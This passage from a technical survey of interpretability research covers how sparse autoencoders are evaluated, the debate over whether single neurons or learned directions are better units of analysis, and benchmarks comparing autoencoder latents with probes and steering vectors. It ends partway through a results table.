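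The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also turn by up to 37 degrees, because they only have to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting positions. If a direction turns straight towards a concept that was at right angles to it, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.6, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. That could be enough for a usable latent, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any given concept. The researchers also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, under which the similarity could rise only to about 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. These losses were small, so freedom to turn can't be the whole explanation.

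The editing test's score averages how well an edit changes the target and how well it leaves everything else alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the random versions 0.49 to 0.51. The test can't distinguish good SAEs from bad ones at that layer, because none of them edited the model successfully. In the table, the frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is also closer to the score for doing nothing than to the trained SAE's score.

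All these SAEs also worked on the activations of a trained language model. Random weights can extract information from meaningful activations, as Schmalwasser and colleagues found when they used them in a bottleneck. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will usually track sentiment fairly well by luck. The comparison therefore measures how much learning the directions or firing patterns adds. It doesn't show that the model lacks concepts or that every trained latent is arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of SAEs.

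### An audit of the standard benchmark

Several of these scores come from SAEBench, the usual set of tests for SAEs on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six SAEBench tests in three ways. First, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any change in the score was noise. Next, Chanin tracked the scores of SAEs during training, since a good score should generally rise as training proceeds and separate better SAEs from worse ones. Finally, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether the higher-scoring ones had recovered more of the true directions.

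Two tests failed, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). TPP starts with probes for several classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'. SCR starts with a probe deliberately trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In both tests, the researcher chooses how many latents to remove.

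| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | Rank correlation with recovery of true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested separately |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not possible |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 | not possible |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
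| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. SCR also ranked better SAEs lower at that setting. With 10 removed, SCR did better on average, but it still rated 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect one that Chanin built from the true directions. At the same setting, TPP's correlation was −0.03. Its 0.60 in the table is not reassuring either, because the correlation was even higher (0.71) when the test used directions too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn.

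The most reliable test was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. It uses 113 datasets instead of the original's 5 and sets the regularisation strength of its probes by cross-validation. It had very little noise and distinguished well between quite different SAEs, but it distinguished poorly between variants of a single design, which are what researchers usually compare. On several other tests, the best of four such variants was different for each of three training seeds.

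In the comparison with random SAEs, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029 in sparse probing, less than the 0.035 that Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference. Korznikov's team used three runs, and the threshold is lower for averages of three, but a gap of this size would be hard to interpret from one run.

Chanin's audit could not compare automated interpretability or causal editing with known directions, because both need real language. This gap is important because researchers usually use automated interpretability to decide that a latent means something, and the method's low noise shows only that it gives the same answer each time.

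### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

Human labels can also serve as known answers. A latent that fires on photographs of striped bellies may be responding to the species that has them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore made pairs of images that differ in only one labelled respect. In synCUB, an image generator changes one attribute of a bird, such as its breast from plain to spotted, and keeps its identity, pose and background. In synCOCO, it removes one kind of object, such as all the umbrellas, from a busy scene. The researchers checked the edited images with a classifier and by hand.

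They trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched latents to labels on the original photographs. Because an SAE may split an attribute such as "striped belly" into several latents, they allowed a small group of latents to represent each attribute. The procedure picks the latent that best fits the labelled images, sets aside the images that latent covers, and looks for another to cover the rest. It stops when F1 no longer improves or the group has three latents.

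The edited pairs then show whether the group responds to the attribute itself:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the group for the added attribute fires, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the removed attribute. Suppose an edit makes the belly striped instead of plain in 100 photographs. If the "striped" group switches on in 60 of them and off in 5, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. If the "plain" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.85 out of a possible 2.

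This score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, and their matching scores were also clearly lower than those of trained SAEs. Three older measures did worse. One, which rates how similar a latent's images are to one another, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from random activations. Another worked on the busy scenes but not on the birds. A third, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours, gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

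This partly answers the doubts about evaluation, since at least some scores can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing. But Klotz and colleagues used fully untrained SAEs, which makes it an easier test than the one with partly random SAEs. Their results don't show whether TAPAScore would distinguish a trained SAE from one with a frozen decoder.

Larger SAEs often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. With TopK SAEs on birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the extra matches must have depended on things that appear with the attribute in ordinary photographs, rather than on the attribute itself. Moderate sizes gave the best balance in most cases, although Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents on the busy scenes. Supervised probes matched the labels better than any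 of the SAEs did.

These tests establish what a latent responds to by changing the image and observing the latent, but they don't examine any later computation that might use the latent.

### When random concepts look faithful

An explanation of a vision model usually consists of a few found concepts and a number for each one's importance. If the explanation is faithful, we should be able to work out the model's answer from these. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that earlier checks gave methods too much help. Some checks rebuild the activation from the concepts and pass it through the model's own last layer, ignoring the stated importances. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues also trains an extra network to rebuild the activation, so the explanation may get credit for what that network does.

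Their own measure, SURF, allows only multiplication and addition:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

The predicted score for class $i$ is the sum, over all concepts, of the amount $p_{i,k}$ of each concept in the image times its importance $\alpha_{i,k}$. A reader could do the same calculation. SURF then compares the predicted scores with the model's scores for every class, including those the model rejects.

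To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made a perfect explanation from the weights of the model's last layer, then replaced its importances with random numbers, and finally its concepts too. SURF gave no error for the perfect explanation and large errors for the two randomized ones. The measure that rebuilds the activation without an added network still gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances. In one of its two versions, the measure with an added network scored the completely random explanation above the perfect one, reproducing the model's chosen class for 98% of images from the random explanation and 9% from the perfect one.

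They then used SURF on seven methods, with five concepts per class, for a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class as the model | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Sparse directions | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | Subspaces, from segmented images | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | Subspaces of several dimensions | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 98.9% | 0.628 |
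| CRAFT | Repeated non-negative factorisation | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained for completeness | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 |

The last column shows the share of the model's probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes. Five methods nearly always identify the right class, but even the best of them misplaces almost a fifth of the probability. An explanation can therefore account for the model's answer of "goldfinch" but give a very wrong idea of how close the model came to answering "yellow warbler".

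Kumar and Ahuja say these methods fail partly because most of them extract the concepts for a class only from images of that class, so the concepts fit other images badly. The test is also harsh on some methods. CRAFT's importances, for example, are Sobol indices, which were never meant as weights in a sum, so CRAFT could find concepts that the model uses and still score poorly. But the result does rule out treating the importances as a formula for the model's answer.

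Adding concepts did not reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, SAEs improved at first and then fluctuated, and the other four methods gained little or got worse on at least one measure. SURF applies only to a model's final layer, where the actual computation is a weighted sum. Explanations of earlier layers have no such simple standard, because the network does further computation between the concepts and the answer.

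## Whether single neurons or learned directions are the better units

Researchers who train an SAE have already decided that the network's own neurons are the wrong units to match with concepts. Much of the field decided this around 2023, but in autumn 2026 several groups challenged it with evidence that neurons in current language models are far easier to describe than earlier work had suggested.

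### Why researchers left neurons for directions

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. It also cites a 2023 OpenAI project that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

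Superposition offers a reason for such mixtures. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three concepts. It can give them three directions at equal angles:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A later layer can read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only A is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts read 0.5 instead of 1. The two neurons can thus represent three concepts, but with errors when concepts occur together. The first neuron is positive for A and negative for both B and C, so no single concept describes it. An SAE is meant to recover the three directions.

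On this account, the network can combine any concepts that rarely occur together, so the mixture in a neuron is arbitrary. But polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If two neurons represent two concepts as the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the directions are at right angles and don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both concepts. So a mixed neuron doesn't show that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

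### Rotating the axes

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested whether neurons are special or merely one set of directions among many. They rotated a layer's activations and looked for concept detectors among the rotated units. With $Q$ for the rotation and $h$ for the activation,

$$h' = Qh, \qquad Q^{\mathsf T}h' = h$$

The second equation means that the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's accuracy need not change. The rotated units matched fewer concepts than the original neurons did. They should have matched as many if concepts were no more likely to align with the neurons' axes than with other directions.

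Rotating a layer's axes can make its individual units less informative. Suppose a layer has one neuron for stripes and one for wheels, so a striped image gives (2, 0) and a wheel gives (0, 2). After a 45-degree rotation, one of the new units has a value of about 1.4 for both images, so that unit alone can't distinguish them, although the two units together still contain all the information. The original axes probably matter because functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately.

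However, neurons can evidently be better than random directions and still worse than well-chosen ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, another early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neurons did worse on both completeness and interpretability.

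Freiesleben accepts that networks learn some human concepts but doubts that single units store them. Transfer learning is one reason to accept the first claim. Parts of a network trained on one task work well on another, so they must have learned patterns that hold beyond one dataset. Networks also appear to use patterns that people don't, since noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

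Freiesleben argues against the idea that single units store concepts, citing results from Network Dissection. The best example detectors overlapped their concepts by at most 30%. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched as many as 37 units in one network. In a follow-up study by Bolei Zhou and others, removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in an extreme case. Freiesleben infers that even removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

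That inference is doubtful. If 37 units serve the same function, removing one should do little harm, but removing them all could do a lot. The matching figures also leave out any neuron whose function isn't among Broden's labels. Freiesleben's conclusion is safer as a claim about the evidence then available than about networks in general.

### The case that mixed neurons were misread

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped build the original case for superposition and now rejects much of it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now explains the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. A second famous example seemed to show InceptionV1 storing a car feature among unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons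 to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons.

InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to problems with the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When the network was retrained with newer architectural features but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons mix unrelated things for lack of room, the smallest versions should have shown such mixing. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. This is better evidence against superposition than reinterpreting an existing neuron, because the two explanations predict different results in small networks.

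For language models, the relevant neurons are in the MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers. Many current models compute a neuron's activation $a$ from two dot products:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w$$

$x$ is the layer's input, and $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed vectors learned in training. SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, is close to zero for strongly negative values, so the first factor works like a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can have a large positive or a large negative activation. Cammarata counts each as a separate "pole".

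In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles separately gives a higher share of units with one main job than counting neurons would, because a neuron whose two poles have unrelated jobs counts as two such units. The estimate also depends on how many of the weaker activations are examined. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, but its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines.

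Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron starts to respond to cases close to the ones it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would call the neuron polysemantic, but the steps between them are reasonable.

### Sparsity, modes and prediction

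*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) tested the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP neurons are divided into groups, and a router chooses a few groups for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero in each forward pass. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of the harm from removing neurons therefore comes from losing the small share of strong activations, and explaining only those leaves out little. But even a small set of active neurons can be hard to interpret, so sparsity alone doesn't show whether each neuron has a single function.

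Tigges and colleagues counted each neuron's jobs by tracing which earlier neurons drove each of its activations and which later neurons used that activation, then clustering these small circuits into "modes". Two texts on different subjects can belong to one mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The analysis includes random directions as a baseline. Without it, a small number of modes would be poor evidence for neurons, because random mixtures of neurons might have just as few.

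Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a passage makes the neuron fire, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict strong activations token by token and put them in place of the real ones | Undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of what could be undone |
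| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The first test is the easiest to pass with a vague description. If a neuron fired only on Colorado's ski resorts, the description "Colorado" would still separate the passages that activate it from random text almost perfectly, because random text rarely mentions Colorado. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in scores that compare top activations with random inputs. The second test is harder to pass with a vague description because the predicted numbers replace the neuron's actual activations inside the model. However, it covers only strong activations, and the missing 27% shows that the descriptions are incomplete even for those.

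### One output for unrelated inputs

A separate study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), supports part of this account. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes neurons fire and what neurons contribute to a model's output. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

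One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only the questions, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable. This possibility is easy to overlook when the options are single units and holistic storage, as in Freiesleben.

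The study measures how often one contribution mixes concepts, so it does not confirm that 90% of poles have one main job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria that researchers use for calling a unit monosemantic: a coherent set of inputs, reliable detection of a concept, a short description, a single causal role, and no smaller components. The "John" neuron, an example of unrelated inputs, arguably passes on causal role and fails on coherent inputs. Researchers who apply different criteria could therefore agree on all the measurements and still report different shares of monosemantic neurons.

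### Objections to the 2026 studies

A neuron can look simple because the sample lacks the inputs that would reveal what else it responds to. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label of one image neuron changed from "pool table" to "horse" when the dataset changed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this problem for the Goodfire studies and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and artificial patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Such tests matter because one purpose of interpretability is to predict how models will behave in situations nobody has examined.

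The writing test partly answers this objection, because the descriptions led to new texts that activated neurons more strongly than a very large corpus did. But an agent that writes texts to fit a description is unlikely to find a function that the description omits. Tigges and colleagues themselves report a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. A rare mode may hardly affect average loss but still matter a great deal when it is active.

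A description written after the fact can also be stretched to cover almost anything. People who had seen only cats and cars might have proposed "things with two round eyes or lights" as confidently as a V shape. The V-shape description is supported only if the neuron also fires on other V shapes and doesn't fire on cats and cars that don't show one. Recursive generalization can be stretched even further, because a short series of steps can connect most pairs of ideas. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

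Tigges and colleagues in effect reply by requiring descriptions to predict new activations and by defining modes by their circuits rather than by similar meanings. Cammarata also warns against relying on the 90% figure and considers why things share a neuron more important than a count. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but the 90% figure still has no fixed meaning.

The results might also be peculiar to the models tested. In inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous group repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

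| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap comes from a group of always-active neurons in their model that they left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that group, it found that about 18% of the model's active neurons were kept under the original rule, or 12% when all of them were ranked together.

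The router may also make neurons seem more selective. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the expert's neurons will seem selective partly because they never receive the others. When the group ignored the router in two mixture-of-experts models and clustered the same tokens with k-means, the neurons appeared nearly as selective. The group has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends much less on the token.

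These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, since 286,000 neurons could each have one, though a complete account of a single token may involve hundreds of thousands of clear parts. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but the sparsity figures published by Tigges and colleagues come from one model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

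### Comparing neurons with learned directions

Showing that neurons are better units than learned directions requires comparing the two on the same model, not just evidence that neurons are interpretable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

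*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, sparse networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Many transcoder latents closely matched single neurons in both direction and activation. The remaining latents represented many interpretable concepts that a researcher would miss by studying only neurons. However, these latents varied with the training seed and did not match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input, so a researcher who relied only on the transcoder could mistake a product of the transcoder's training for a part of the model.

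Groups of neurons are a possible compromise. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) extracted sets of neurons that act together and found them about as interpretable as SAE latents. Groups for specific concepts reused neurons from groups for broader ones. The concepts that share a neuron can therefore be related rather than an arbitrary mix.

The best unit may also depend on the part of the network. Transformers pass information between layers through the residual stream, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which all write to a stream of only 768 numbers. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons. If superposition were everywhere, interference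 would create too much noise, and correcting it would probably use more resources than superposition saved. On this view, neurons are suitable units for MLP layers, and learned directions are suitable for the stream. This prediction is based mainly on toy models and theory, but it would explain how SAEs trained on the stream and studies of MLP neurons could both find something real.

Even perfect units would not make a network easy to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons as polysemantic, and they also identify a problem with the connections between units. Because all units pass information through the same narrow stream, two that are never active together can have a large calculated connection, which an analyst reading the weights could mistake for part of a mechanism.

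One weakness of learned directions is that their meaning can change with the strength at which they are added, so a name tested at one strength may fail at another. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produced one behaviour alone but produced an unrelated third when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the results don't show that directions found by SAEs usually do.

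## Whether found concepts beat simpler methods on practical tasks

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so arguments about the right units are hard to settle. In 2025, several groups asked instead whether found concepts help people do practical tasks better than the best simple method. SAEs mostly did worse than the simple methods, but in nearly all of these tasks the user already knew the concept.

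### What a practical test can show

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. A task such as spotting harmful requests can be scored without judging how convincing an explanation sounds, and ordinary methods can attempt it too.

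An SAE can find the right concepts and still do worse than a probe on a practical task. Suppose it correctly finds that a bird classifier represents "yellow belly", "black wings" and "short bill". Someone who wants to detect goldfinches could use the "yellow belly" latent, but it would also fire on yellow warblers. A probe trained on labelled goldfinches would do better because it can combine all three concepts with any other sign of the species in the network's activations. Doing well on these tasks also wouldn't prove that an SAE's concepts are right, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones on some of them.

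### Probes on 113 datasets

The broadest comparison comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through the language model Gemma 2 9B and recorded one layer's activation at the last token. An ordinary probe learns from that activation directly. For an SAE probe, they passed the activation through an SAE and ranked each latent $i$ by how much its average strength differs between the two classes:

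$$\text{difference}_i = \left|\,\text{mean of } z_i \text{ on "yes" texts} - \text{mean of } z_i \text{ on "no" texts}\,\right|$$

They trained a logistic regression on only the top 16 or 128 latents. If latents match real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to overfit a small or faulty sample.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has five ordinary kinds of probe, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the probe with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, first with only the ordinary probes and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding an option can lower test performance because a probe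 sometimes wins on validation data by luck.

The researchers then made the tasks harder, in ways that should have favoured SAEs:

| Difficulty | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Adding SAE probes gave no average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Adding SAE probes gave no average improvement |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | SAE probes did no better than logistic regression |
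| Shifted data | Eight tasks with changed test texts, such as translations | SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression |

One failure on shifted data has a clear cause, which is that a latent described as detecting mentions of living rooms was accurate only for English text. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one at all. Removing latents that looked irrelevant helped on two of three tasks, but recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

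An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate against ordinary last-token probes was 19.6%, compared with 2.2% when both used only the last token. The ordinary probes were at a disadvantage because they still saw only one token, so the researchers trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The SAE win rate then fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

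Performance on these tasks rose slightly across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. The sae-probes benchmark, the most reliable test in Chanin's audit, uses the same 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve probes only a little, so their result is stronger evidence about which tool to use for classification than about what Gemma represents.

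### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a single task with an obvious use, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The training data included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It also included harmless requests that contain alarming text, such as a request to count its words. The test data came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks, so a probe that had only learned the wording of the training prompts would fail.

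An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A single SAE latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training set and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new data. The SAEs had learned from general text, so the team also trained them on conversations, which closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

One explanation is that the SAE had split "harmful intent" among many latents, so a probe limited to a few would miss most of it. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation. This probe could draw on every latent, but it was still significantly worse on new data than a probe on the original activation. The SAE had apparently discarded relevant information. It remains unclear whether the model has one concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed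 to learn, or whether the ordinary probe combines many concepts into a direction that the model doesn't use as a unit.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. The team had learned from the latents that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and removed these differences before training any probes. Without that cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to rely on brackets.

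These results and similar ones from other groups led the DeepMind team to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help in exploring mysterious failures, but they no longer thought SAEs would transform interpretability, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

A probe only detects a concept, while steering tries to make a model express one, usually by adding a direction to its activations as it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The 500 concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE latents, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. The test set deliberately included misleading texts that use a related word in a different sense.

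One of the rivals is about as simple as a method can be. It subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average activation of texts with it:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

The method detects the concept by taking the dot product of a new activation with $w$, and steers by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activation. If the examples are one yellow-bellied bird with activation (2, 1, 0) and one grey-bellied bird with activation (0, 1, 2), $w$ is (2, 0, −2), and the two birds score 4 and −4.

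For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0, where an ordinary average would give 1.5. This affects how strong steering is scored, because stronger steering made models follow instructions less well with every method.

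| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
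| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' poor performance at detection came from the descriptions of their latents. The latent described as representing a concept often detected it poorly, but a search with labelled examples usually found one that detected it well. Word counts alone did about as well as the latents chosen this way, so these texts were also fairly easy to classify without looking inside the model. Wu and colleagues accept that automated descriptions explain at least part of the poor results, because they tend to concern particular words and miss broader ideas.

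Better labels didn't improve steering. The latents that detected concepts well steered the model slightly worse than the original latents did. The gap was larger for the linear probe, which had nearly the best detection score and the lowest steering score in the table. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor at making the model express it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs steered nearly as well as the reference LoRA results on AxBench. Even with only the interpretability parts of the procedure, they found latents with surprisingly strong causal effects that matched their labels. The SAEs also didn't seem to need to be very sparse. This shows that an SAE can contain much better steering directions than Wu and colleagues obtained from it. It doesn't make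 SAEs the best choice for a user who can prompt the model, because prompting had beaten LoRA by a wide margin and the supervised procedure loses the advantage of not needing labels.

### Concepts with more than two values

One direction may be enough to represent a concept that a text either mentions or doesn't, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But "animals" covers lions, geckos and bees, and moving further along a single direction can't specify which animal. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared ten methods on six concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years.

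Several of the methods represent a concept by a centre $b$ and a few directions, the columns of a matrix $L$:

$$\text{concept} = \{\,b + Lq\,\}$$

The centre is the average activation for the concept. Changing the numbers in $q$ moves from one part of the concept to another, for example from mammals towards birds. To test a representation, the researchers drew random points $s$ from it and moved the model's activation $h$ part of the way towards each one:

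$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha s$$

They then had the model answer ordinary requests. To AxBench's three ratings they added a fourth, for diversity, which is high when the answers mention many different animals from many different groups. A method that always produced "dog" would do badly on it. The overall score is again a harmonic mean from 0 to 2:

| How the concept is represented | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3.5 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
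|---|---|---|---|---|
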